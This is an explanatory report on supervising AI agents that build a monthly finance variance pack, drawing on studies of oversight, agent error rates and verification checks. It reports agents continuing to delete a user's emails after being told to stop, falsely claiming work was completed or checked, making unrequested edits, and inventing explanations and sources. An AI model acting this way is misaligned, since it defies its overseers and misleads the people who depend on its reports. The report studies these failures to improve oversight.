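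In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people finished runs and asked whether the answers were correct. They tried three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short account linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a *specification*, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longer with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

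People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The same could easily happen with the variance pack, because "Opened twelve ledgers, matched account codes, subtracted budget" sounds reasonable even if the agent subtracted the wrong budget.

The third study, with 12 new participants, compared the ordinary trace with a redesigned display built around the specification. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click through to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

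| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display | Effect size g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the person found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the person missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

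The *effect size* g expresses a difference between two averages in relation to how much the individual results vary:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average with the redesigned display, M₂ is the average with the ordinary trace, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual results typically lie from the average. J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. For the time people took to find an error, M₁ − M₂ is −41.2 seconds, s is about 61.7 seconds and J is 0.97, which gives −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the redesigned display. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, whatever the sign.

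People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace (72.9 percent) and 37 of 48 with the redesigned display (77.1 percent), a difference of only two verdicts. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the redesign didn't help them catch more errors. They also imply that people wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the redesigned display, which accounts for the difference.

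More worryingly, people who missed an error with the redesigned display were more confident than people who missed one with the ordinary trace. The ticks may be part of the reason. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A checklist that the agent fills in for the variance pack would have the same weakness.

With so few participants, all of these effects are uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the time to find an error, the range includes zero, so the speed-up could be due to chance. For accuracy, it runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out that better displays improve accuracy. For participants' confidence, the range barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Some participants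 probably missed more than one of those errors, which makes the evidence weaker than if 11 different people had each missed one.

The setting may also have made people look more careful than they usually are. They knew their job was to judge the answers, and they had a browser, which many used to redo the task. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

A larger experiment also found that people miss errors when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when the code looked plausible and passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many had made only generic checks that couldn't have revealed it. Opening the workbook and seeing twelve tidy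 sheets with no error messages is a check of this kind.

### How experienced users supervise

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely monitored a run as it happened. Most gave the agent small tasks, which left little to watch. When one developer saw an agent going wrong, new instructions didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

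The developers also took four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work, and each has an equivalent in the analyst's job:

| Developers' shortcut | Equivalent for the variance pack |
|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a true account of what the agent did | The plan names the January budget, so the workbook must use it |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The total matches, so every account code must be right |
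| Skim for anything odd | The slides look normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The explanation for a department she doesn't know sounds plausible |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can review everything an agent does. They held the interviews in July and August 2025. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so the findings may not describe how people supervise a run of several hours.

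In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

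Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they step in when something needs correcting instead of approving each action. It acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even when long turns were most common, only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who interrupts after half a minute has seen most of what the agent did, but an analyst who was away for much of a two-hour run has not.

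Anthropic also warns that software is comparatively easy to test, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. The developers tend to let the agent run and step in when a test fails, but the analyst can do this only if she has something equivalent to a test.

### Whether agents push people out of supervision

Supervision may become harder the more a person relies on agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using and overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more material than a person can follow, and she gets used to approving its frequent requests without thinking. Because she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill and knowledge of the situation needed to notice a rare mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this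 "irony of automation" in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add that bad supervision could make later agents harder to supervise. Developers often use people's approval as a sign of success when training or evaluating models. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more such summaries.

The claim about fatigue has better support than the claim about lost skill. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in the Anthropic experiment fits the first, but the sessions were too short to test the second. For the longer-term loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of people writing with AI and users' own accounts. They propose the training effect only as a possibility. Their evidence on agents also includes the developer interviews, which Passi helped analyse. Still, after a year of receiving finished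 packs, the analyst may no longer know that Facilities always has a low October, and an odd figure will then look ordinary to her.

Mitchell and colleagues regard better tools as necessary but insufficient, because no display can make up for a reader who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. They also warn that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. The specification display may have helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more.

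Automatic review is a better safeguard against harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier's success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. If the classifier handles routine permissions, the analyst can focus more on the budget and the account codes, which the classifier doesn't check.

She can also have the agent stop less often, at points where a decision matters. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Some rejections may only mean that the user had a new idea, but people evidently do consider the plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, so that a person can judge related changes together.

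### Three stops for the variance pack

The analyst could make six separate requests, one for each part of the pack. If that is too many, the agent could do the work as one job and stop three times, so that the analyst can still make the most useful checks.

After looking through the folder, but before calculating anything, the agent writes a plan that lists the files it will use, the rules it will apply and the assumptions it has made. The analyst checks that the agent has found all twelve ledgers and the January budget, and that it will count the relocation cost in October's variance but not in the forecast. This check takes a few minutes and can prevent a misunderstanding from affecting all 400 figures. It can't reveal a fault in the calculation, because "combine the ledgers" looks the same in a plan whether or not the program will later drop the credit notes.

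After extracting the data, the agent has saved one table with every posting and another with the budgets. The analyst compares the line count and the twelve departmental totals with the figures she kept out of the brief, then reads through the new or changed account codes. Like a failed test in the programming experiment, a total that is off by $6,000 exposes an error that nobody would otherwise notice. At this point the agent can correct it without rebuilding anything else.

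The agent stops for review before it makes the deck and memo, because a wrong figure is easier to correct in one file than in three. By then it has completed the workbook and listed a reason and a source for every large variance. The analyst checks that the variances add up, compares a few with the approved budget and reads the reasons. This stop takes longest because it requires judgement. She still has to check the deck and memo when they come back.

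She can write the stops into the brief:

> Show me your plan and your assumptions, then wait for my answer. Stop again when the table of postings and the table of budgets are saved, and give me the line count and the total for each department. When the workbook and the list of reasons are ready, stop a third time and wait for me to approve them before you start the deck or the memo.

An agent may ignore an instruction to stop for a check. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued after she told it to stop. The analyst can enforce the stops by first asking only for the plan, then making a new request after each check. If a check fails, she can correct the brief and restart from the last file she approved, since giving the agent new instructions partway through a run may not work.

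The agent should also be free to ask questions between the stops. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that people fix in advance from requests that an agent makes when it is uncertain. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not ask at the right moments. The fixed stops are useful because they don't depend on the agent noticing that it has a problem.

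The agent waits at each stop until the analyst replies. She can reduce the delay by starting the task when she has an hour free, because the first two stops will probably come early and take little time. The third can wait until the afternoon.

She should also find out whether her checks work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging supervision by the errors people detect, the time they take and how well they recover. A log of what she finds at each stop would give her the errors and the time. If the log stays empty for six months, the agent may be making no mistakes, or she may have stopped noticing them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to find out which. A colleague could change one departmental total in a copy of the October tables and see whether the analyst finds it. They also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. She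 could prepare one department's variances by hand each month, which would keep her familiar with the accounts and give her an independent result to compare with the agent's.

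## What goes wrong in the files that come back

The analyst will notice some faults in the October pack immediately and others perhaps never. If the deck is missing, she will see that as soon as she opens the folder, but a workbook that takes one department's budget from the wrong file looks the same as a correct one. A *silent error* is a fault that neither the agent's closing message nor the look of the file reveals.

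The table sorts faults by how they show, with an invented example of each:

| Fault | Example in the variance pack | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusable file | PowerPoint can't open the deck | When she opens the folder |
| Ignored instruction | The deck has 14 slides instead of ten | When she rereads the brief |
| Wrong source, period or unit | The Training budget comes from the June revision | When she compares it with the approved budget |
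| Typed-in number | The Facilities total is the number 212,400 instead of a sum | When someone corrects a ledger and the total stays the same |
| Unsupported claim or invented reference | The memo blames Marketing's overspend on a trade fair and cites a file that doesn't exist | When someone looks for the file |
| Unrequested change | The agent rounds every Software posting to whole dollars while tidying the table | When she compares the table with the ledger |
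| Disagreement between files | Travel is $27,000 over budget in the workbook and $31,000 over on slide seven | When she reads the two side by side |
| False report of completion | The closing message mentions twelve ledgers, but the agent read eleven | When she compares the message with the trace |

One cause can produce several of these faults. Suppose the agent's program can't read the Training ledger and carries on without it. The workbook then shows no spending on training, and the agent writes a memo explaining a saving that never happened. It may still claim in its closing message that all twelve ledgers are in the pack.

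### Broken files and wrong settings

*Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of faults in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It describes OfficeEval, a Microsoft Research test made up of 200 practical tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, which certifies people's computer skills. A typical task asks for 5 to 15 operations on a file, such as adding a pivot table, a three-column layout or a slide transition. A program checks the finished files against 7,118 criteria. One criterion, worth 0.8 of a task's 100 points, requires a certain phrase to be in a certain font.

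Lv and colleagues tested models in two ways. In the first, the model wrote one program and got no feedback from running it. In the second, a coding agent had more tools and up to an hour to run its program, read the errors and try again.

| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | All tasks | Tasks where the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | 41.6 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 36.6 | 61.5% |
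| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 30.2 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 56.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 42.3 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 98.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 | 99.0% |

Solutions that exam candidates had posted online averaged 95.5 points, which shows that high scores are possible but not how an ordinary office worker would do. The original tasks are in Chinese, but language explains little of the difficulty for the strongest models. The best one-attempt score on an English translation was still only 40.0.

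The two set-ups lost their points in very different ways:

| Type of error | Opus 4.7, one attempt | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashed | 51.8% | 7.9% |
| Right operation, wrong setting | 29.8% | 89.7% |
| Operation missing or misunderstood | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| An earlier error caused this one | 0.9% | none |
| The software library couldn't do it | 0.2% | none |

Codex rarely crashed or skipped an operation. Nearly all its losses came from wrong details, such as a style's internal name, a colour code or a unit. A person can pick a built-in footer from a gallery in two or three clicks, but an agent that writes code has to know Word's internal name for that footer. Some of these errors became visible only because the program no longer crashed before reaching them. Lv and colleagues caution that their labels are a rough diagnosis and may overstate the share of wrong settings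 for Codex.

Many of the lost points are for details that would matter little to a finance director, such as a shade of blue. The Excel score is a poor guide to whether the numbers are right, because only 171 of the 7,118 criteria concern formulas, pivot tables and conditional formatting. In one Excel task, every formula was correct, but the file lost 13 points on chart settings alone.

Some wrong settings do cause trouble later. In one Word task, Opus 4.7 rebuilt a footer by hand instead of inserting the built-in one. The equivalent in the variance pack would be slide numbers typed as plain text, which would look right until the analyst moved a slide.

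An agent can also make a document worse by repeatedly repairing it. On 23 of the 200 tasks, Codex scored lower than the same model did with a single attempt, sometimes because later changes broke a working document.

### Wrong sources, periods and units

A workbook can open cleanly, follow the template and still answer a slightly different question from the one the analyst asked. One of the 50 office tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) leaves room for many such errors. The agent gets a table of hospital wards, a log of admissions and a policy on bed status, and has to calculate the percentage of its beds that each ward used each month. It must match ward names across the files, put dates into one format, keep to the reporting period, make the summary sheet consistent with the detailed one and divide by the number of beds that the policy prescribes. If it counts a closed bed as available,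 the percentage will be wrong but still believable.

The same mistakes can happen in the variance pack. An invoice dated 30 September that reached the ledger on 2 October could belong to either month, depending on the company's rule. If the agent reads one department's budget as dollars when it is in thousands of dollars, the error will be obvious. But if it reads a €9,000 subscription as $9,000, the error in the Software variance will be too small to notice.

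GPT-5.5 averaged 86.05 out of 100 on the office tasks when it ran in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 83.23. The scores include partial credit, because most of each task's score is the share of fixed checks that the files pass. A workbook with the right sheets, columns and ward names could earn most of its points even if the number of beds was wrong.

Typed-in numbers can be correct when the agent delivers the file and become wrong later. An agent that writes a program to add up the ledgers can easily save only the results, so the Facilities total in the workbook, 212,400, is a number rather than a formula. If a colleague corrects a $1,200 posting the next day, the total doesn't change, and nothing on the screen shows that it's out of date. A reader also can't click on the cell to see where the total came from.

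### Invented reasons and references

The memo is much more prone than the workbook to unsupported claims, because it has to explain the figures. A language model writes text that resembles other text of the same kind, and most variance memos give a reason for every large variance. If the folder contains no reason for Marketing's overspend, the model may still supply a plausible one, such as "higher spending on trade fairs". That may be true, but the analyst has no grounds for saying so to the finance director.

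Asking for a source after every explanation makes such claims easier to check, but the agent can make up the source too. The memo might cite "Marketing notes, 14 October" when the folder has no such file, which anyone who looks for it will quickly discover. A reference to a real file that doesn't contain the reason is harder to catch, because the analyst has to open the file and read it. The error is even harder to catch if the file mentions the trade fair but gives its cost as $3,000, when the memo uses the fair to explain an overspend of $19,000.

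Figures can be unsupported too, like the ticket price that the agent estimated in the aquarium experiment. An estimate does no harm if the agent labels it as one, but an unlabelled estimate in a table of 400 figures looks the same as the rest.

Tests that check a file's structure do little to detect this kind of fault. A memo with the right fonts, headings and page count could score highly on a test like OfficeEval even if all its explanations were made up.

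### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent asked to correct one thing may change too little or too much. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) gives the example of a workbook in which two digits of California's electricity total for January are swapped, so it reads 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The total also appears in a chart in a slide deck. An agent *under-edits* if it corrects the workbook but not the chart, and *over-edits* if it corrects both but also rewrites the raw records.

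*WordInferBench* (2026) therefore gives two verdicts on each edited Word document, one on the requested change and one on everything else that its program can compare. A single unrelated difference is enough to fail the second. This would be the right standard for the analyst's ledgers. If she asks for a corrected account code and the agent also changes a supplier's name that it takes for a typo, her table no longer matches the accounting system.

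Agents also sometimes add sentences that reveal what they were meant to remove. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to take a planned staff cut in Marketing out of the memo before it circulates. The agent deletes the paragraph, then adds, "This version no longer mentions the planned staff cut in Marketing." *Nothing to See Here* (2026) studies such leftovers in documents by models including GPT-5.6. The removed information could be recovered from 303 of 1,239 documents, and from 24 without the sentence that gave it away.

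### DELEGATE-52

The largest study of unrequested changes is DELEGATE-52, described in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The Microsoft researchers tested how well 19 models preserve a document through a long series of edits when nobody checks the steps in between. They used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

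Their method avoids the need for a correct answer to every edit. Each edit comes with a second instruction that reverses it, so a model that makes no mistakes will end up with the original document. The score measures how close the result is:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k interactions, and *sim* is a similarity between 0 and 1. Each pair of instructions takes two interactions, so 20 interactions make ten round trips. Every field has its own program for calculating the similarity. The program ignores harmless differences, such as the order of a recipe's ingredients, but lowers the score a lot if 200 grams of butter become 800.

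The accounting example uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. One instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. The next, given in a new session, is to merge the files into one ledger in date order. Other edits split the ledger by the person reimbursed, convert the amounts to euros or rewrite everything in another bookkeeping format. The model also receives five documents it doesn't need, including the club's reimbursement policy.

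Suppose the ledger has a $240 entry for pizza at a workshop. When the model splits the ledger, it may put the entry under neither food nor events, so the merged ledger is one entry short. It may copy the amount as $420, so the number of entries is right but the total is wrong. Or it may attach the $240 to the wrong person, in which case both the count and the total are still right. Laban and colleagues distinguished missing from altered content in this way across all fields. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the best models mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

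These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
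| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

A large drop means a loss of at least ten points in one round trip. The three best models lost 25 points on average, which the paper's abstract loosely describes as corrupting 25 percent of a document's content. One badly wrong quantity can lower the score more than several small errors, so a 25-point loss doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of the lines in a ledger are wrong.

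Results varied greatly between fields. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for unsupervised work in a field if it scored at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files without loss, but models did badly in other fields, including earnings statements.

**Scores after two interactions didn't predict scores after twenty.** After one round trip (two interactions), GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level, at 91.5 and 91.1 percent. After ten, GPT-5 was at 48.3 percent and Kimi at 64.1. If every later round trip had preserved the same share as the first, both would have ended near 40 percent (0.915¹⁰ is 0.41 and 0.911¹⁰ is 0.39).

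The damage came mostly in a few large drops, which accounted for more than 80 percent of the total loss for every model. Between these drops, the models often got through a round trip almost perfectly. A test with one round trip will therefore miss most of these failures, and a model may look good because it was lucky. GPT-5 had fewer large drops than Kimi in the first round trip (14.9 percent of runs compared with 18.5), but by the third it had more (42.1 percent compared with 33.7). Early damage can also make a later edit impossible, for example if the model has to split a category that has already disappeared.

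Other causes of damage also had a larger effect over time. Removing the unneeded documents improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after twenty. At the end, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 percent with documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 59.9 percent with documents of 10,000 tokens.

**Basic tools didn't help.** In the main experiment, the models had no tools and returned the whole edited document as text. Laban and colleagues then let four OpenAI models read and write files and run code. All four did worse, by six points on average. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent.

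With tools, these models had to read two to five times as much text, because tool use adds to the record of a session. They made limited use of code. The edits required reading and judgement, such as deciding which expenses count as food, so a short program couldn't do the whole job. The models often wrote out the new file themselves, which could introduce copying errors on any line. GPT-5.4 used code for 45 percent of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10 percent, so stronger models may get more out of the same tools.

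*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) supports this explanation with a different kind of text, the configuration files that control software. Leading models rewrote a whole file faithfully most of the time, but having the model name the change and a fixed program carry it out was more reliable. Having the model write the edit in a standard change format was less safe. A lenient program could apply 96.4 percent of 415 such edits by a Sonnet model, but the paper puts the share of misapplied edits at 14 to 20 percent. These are silent errors, because the change lands on the wrong line and no error message appears.

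### How far DELEGATE-52 applies to the variance pack

Microsoft, the organisation behind the study, has since narrowed the claim. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that it doesn't measure whether models complete their tasks or satisfy users. It gives a loss of 19 to 34 percent for strong models, a range that covers the five best in the original table. It also argues that commercial products can limit the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such a product and gives no measurements of one in its reply.

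DELEGATE-52 uses plain text in all 52 fields, so it contains no Excel workbooks, Word documents or PowerPoint decks. This matters because an agent usually changes a workbook by running a program that alters certain cells and leaves the rest as they were, rather than by retyping it. That should prevent most copying errors, but the program may change the wrong cells.

Nobody would split and merge a ledger ten times, either. The files at risk are the ones the analyst keeps reusing, such as the list that matches account codes to budget lines. If she has the agent update this list every month and never compares it with an older version, that is quite close to the experiment. Her ledgers are safer because she gets new ones from the accounting system every month, so damage in October's copy can't carry over into November.

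Each step in DELEGATE-52 ran in a new session, so the model had no record of earlier edits. Laban and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real work is also spread over several days and people. The setup resembles the work of an analyst who makes a new request for each part of the pack, except that she checks each file before starting the next part, and no one checked the files between steps in the experiment.

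The scores could also be too high, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse and so can score better than an attempt at the whole edit. Another model reviewed 12,409 steps and judged that 16.7 percent carried out only part of the instruction.

Finally, the models are old for November 2026. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March. Scores rose from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so current models would probably do better, and the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to what an office agent will do to a workbook today. The pattern of long error-free stretches and sudden large losses is more useful, because it means several months without errors are weak evidence that the next month will be free of them.

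### Disagreement between the workbook, the slides and the memo

Most figures in the variance pack appear more than once, so a late correction can leave the files contradicting one another, as happened in DeliverBench. If a corrected ledger reduces Travel's overspend from $31,000 to $27,000, the agent has to find every place that depends on the old figure.

Searching the memo for the old figure, "31,000", finds only some of the sentences that may need correcting. Changing the figure could also make sentences that don't contain it false, such as "Travel had the second-largest overspend" or "Two departments caused most of the total."

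*EditPropBench* (2026) tests this with scientific manuscripts. It changes one fact and checks whether a model also updates the statements that depend on it. In 461 difficult cases, the dependence was implicit or freely worded, and by the benchmark's definition find-and-replace could not solve them. The five models succeeded in between about 15 and 70 percent of these cases, with a Claude Opus model doing best.

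That model's score fell from 70.5 to 55.5 percent when it had to write a plan before editing. A plan still lets the analyst check which budget the agent will use, but she can't assume that it will make the agent find every sentence that needs to change. These results date from May 2026 and concern research papers, which are longer and denser than a two-page memo.

### Reports of work that the agent didn't do

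The message an agent writes at the end of a run about what it has done is generated text, like the memo, and can be wrong in the same ways. "I reconciled all twelve ledgers and checked every figure in the deck against the workbook" may describe what the agent planned to do rather than what it did. Copilot Cowork's "Done" label means only that the run has ended, so it is no better evidence of what the agent did.

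Some false reports are easy to spot. On GDPval, for example, some models failed to provide promised files. A false claim that the work was checked does more harm, because the analyst may rely on it and skip her own check.

One likely cause of false reports of success is that an agent assumes a task is finished because its code ran. In OfficeEval, Codex's code ran without error in 99 percent of tasks, but the files earned only 68.8 percent of the points. An agent that checked only for error messages would have reported success almost every time. Another cause is partial work. In about one of every six steps that a reviewing model examined for DELEGATE-52, the model being tested had carried out a simpler version of the instruction. It would be false to report such a step as complete, even though most of the work was there.

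Neither study recorded what the systems said about their work, so these figures show how often a confident report would have been wrong, but not how often agents gave one. If an agent returns eleven of twelve departments and says that the Training ledger wouldn't open, the analyst has a small job left to do, but if it reports that all twelve are there, she may not notice the gap.

### Which faults newer models have reduced

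*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of recent models on complete office tasks. Its 406 test tasks come from assignments that arose in simulations of 23 organisations staffed by AI models. Each task has about 45 files on average. A system passes a task only if it meets every applicable requirement, and the most important requirements count as critical.

| Model | Passed, all tasks | Passed, finance tasks | Tasks that missed a critical requirement |
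|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.4% | 88.1% | 20.8% |
| Grok-4.7 | 58.4% | 65.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.7% | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.4% | 40.3% | 53.3% |

GPT-5.4, one of the best models in DELEGATE-52, passed 30.5 percent of these tasks. Astra's 74.4 percent is a very large improvement in about six months, and much higher than its pass rate on Agents' Last Exam. Real office folders may well be harder, because the organisations in OfficeTown are artificial and a language model drafted the requirements, though 71 experts commented on them.

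Progress has been uneven, with more of it on the faults that people notice first. Crashed programs and files that won't open have become much rarer, partly because agents now run their code and fix it, which helps even without a better model. Lost content also seems to be less of a problem, since the models that dropped entries in DELEGATE-52 were mainly the weaker ones.

The evidence that agents are improving is weaker for work where they have to decide what is right. Even Astra missed at least one critical requirement in 84 of 404 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did so in two of every five. An agent can have a high average score and still miss critical requirements. GPT-5.6 Terra earned more partial credit than Opus 5.5 (76.1 points to 67.5) but fully completed fewer tasks.

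For the analyst, the remaining faults are therefore likely to be in files that open, look professional and are mostly right. Astra's finance result is the most encouraging figure in the table, but Astra still failed at least one requirement in about one finance assignment in eight.

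## Checking the returned files

A faulty pack may look finished, so the analyst needs checks that can detect faults even when nothing looks wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) assigns each kind of fault to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. In the variance pack, totals and formulas can check the arithmetic, which leaves the analyst more time to check the reasons in the memo and look for anything missing.

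### The order of the checks

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All files present and editable | A missing deck, a workbook that won't open, a chart pasted as a picture | Anything wrong with the content |
| Control totals | A skipped ledger, a posting dropped or counted twice | Errors that cancel, such as a cost under the wrong heading |
| Comparison with the originals | A rounded posting, a rewritten account list | Mistakes in new material, which has no original |
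| Formulas, ranges and units | A typed-in total, a budget in thousands | A valid formula that subtracts the wrong budget |
| Key figures traced to their source | A figure from the June revision, an unlabelled estimate | A mistake in the source itself |
| Citations opened and read | An invented file, a real file that doesn't support the claim | A reason that the memo leaves out |
| Agreement across the three files | A Travel overspend of $27,000 in one file and $31,000 in another | A wrong figure that all three files repeat |
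| Assumptions and omissions | A large variance with no explanation | A gap that the analyst didn't think to look for |
| Judgement by someone who knows the subject | A reason that fits the figures but isn't true | Small errors that look normal |

The analyst does the quickest and most decisive checks first. If the workbook covers only eleven ledgers, she can send it back before reading a memo based on it. After a correction, she repeats the checks from the beginning, because the agent may have damaged something that had already passed.

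She opens the files in Excel, PowerPoint and Word rather than in the agent's preview, and makes a small edit in each. This takes a few minutes. Zhou and colleagues' grading program begins the same way.

### Control totals

Suppose the workbook gives spending, budget and variance for ten kinds of cost in each of the twelve departments, plus each department's totals for all three. That makes 396 figures. The other four are the company's total spending, budget and variance, and the number of ledger lines.

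The accounting system shows 60,000 lines and spending of $3,482,150, and the approved budget is $3,300,000 (all invented figures). The workbook should match these figures and show a variance of $182,150. The analyst then compares the workbook's twelve departmental totals with the ones she kept out of the brief. She should add up each department's ten figures with her own formula, because the agent may have typed the total in separately.

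A total also adds up the errors. If e₁ to e₁₀ are the errors in a department's ten spending figures, the total is right only when

e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀ = 0

If one figure is wrong, even by a dollar, this equation never balances. If two are wrong, it balances only if one is too high by exactly as much as the other is too low. Two copying mistakes would rarely cancel out this way, but a wrong classification always creates two errors that do. The $6,000 invoice booked under training instead of travel, for example, makes training $6,000 too high and travel $6,000 too low.

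The accounting system can also give company-wide totals for each kind of cost, which would reveal the misplaced invoice. Checking both row and column totals misses an error only if at least four figures are wrong and the errors cancel out in every row and column.

### Why a spot check isn't enough

A common alternative is to pick some figures at random and compare them with the ledgers. Suppose four of the 400 figures are wrong and the analyst checks 40. The first wrong figure has a 360 in 400 chance of falling outside her sample. If it does, 359 of the remaining 399 places are also outside, and so on for all four:

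P(no wrong figure in the sample) = 360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397 = 0.655

She therefore has only a 34.5 percent chance of checking even one of the wrong figures. To raise this to 95 percent, she needs a sample of n figures for which

(400 − n)(399 − n)(398 − n)(397 − n) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≤ 0.05

With 210 figures, the left side is 0.0501, which is just too high. With 211 it is 0.0490, so she would have to check 211 figures, more than half the workbook. Even then, there is only an 8 percent chance that her sample includes all four wrong figures. If she finds a wrong figure, she should look for its cause and for other figures with the same fault.

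The calculation also assumes that she recognises every wrong figure she checks. If she recognised 60 percent of them, which is about average in spreadsheet experiments, she would find an error in a sample of 40 only 22 percent of the time.

Spot checks work better when one mistake affects many figures. If the agent took one department's budget from the June revision, it could get 24 figures wrong: eleven budgets, eleven variances, and the company's total budget and variance. A random sample of 40 figures would include at least one of them 93 percent of the time. Checking one budget figure from each of the twelve departments would find this mistake every time. But neither method is likely to catch a single wrong posting.

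### Comparing every figure

A spreadsheet can compare 400 figures as easily as 40. The analyst exports the ledgers from the accounting system again so that she isn't relying on the agent's copies. She makes a pivot table that adds up the postings by department and kind of cost, places the agent's spending figures next to it, and subtracts one set from the other. Every difference should be zero, apart from rounding.

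She compares the budget figures with the approved budget in the same way, then recalculates every variance as spending minus budget. A colleague who programs could turn the whole comparison into a script that runs each month. Before relying on the comparison, she should change one figure by a dollar in a copy of the workbook and make sure that the comparison reports the change.

Because this comparison covers each figure separately, it finds errors that cancel out in a total. The misplaced $6,000 invoice, for example, appears as one difference of −$6,000 and another of +$6,000. The comparison also shows exactly where the errors are, whereas a wrong departmental total shows only that there is an error somewhere in the department.

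The comparison still misses some errors. If her pivot table uses an account list that the agent has changed, it will repeat the agent's wrong classification, so she should use the list she approved and read any new codes herself. The comparison also can't catch errors in the sources, because it only checks that the workbook matches them. If a colleague booked the invoice under training in the first place, the ledger, the workbook and the pivot table will all contain the same error. The same happens if an invoice belongs to September or never reached the ledger.

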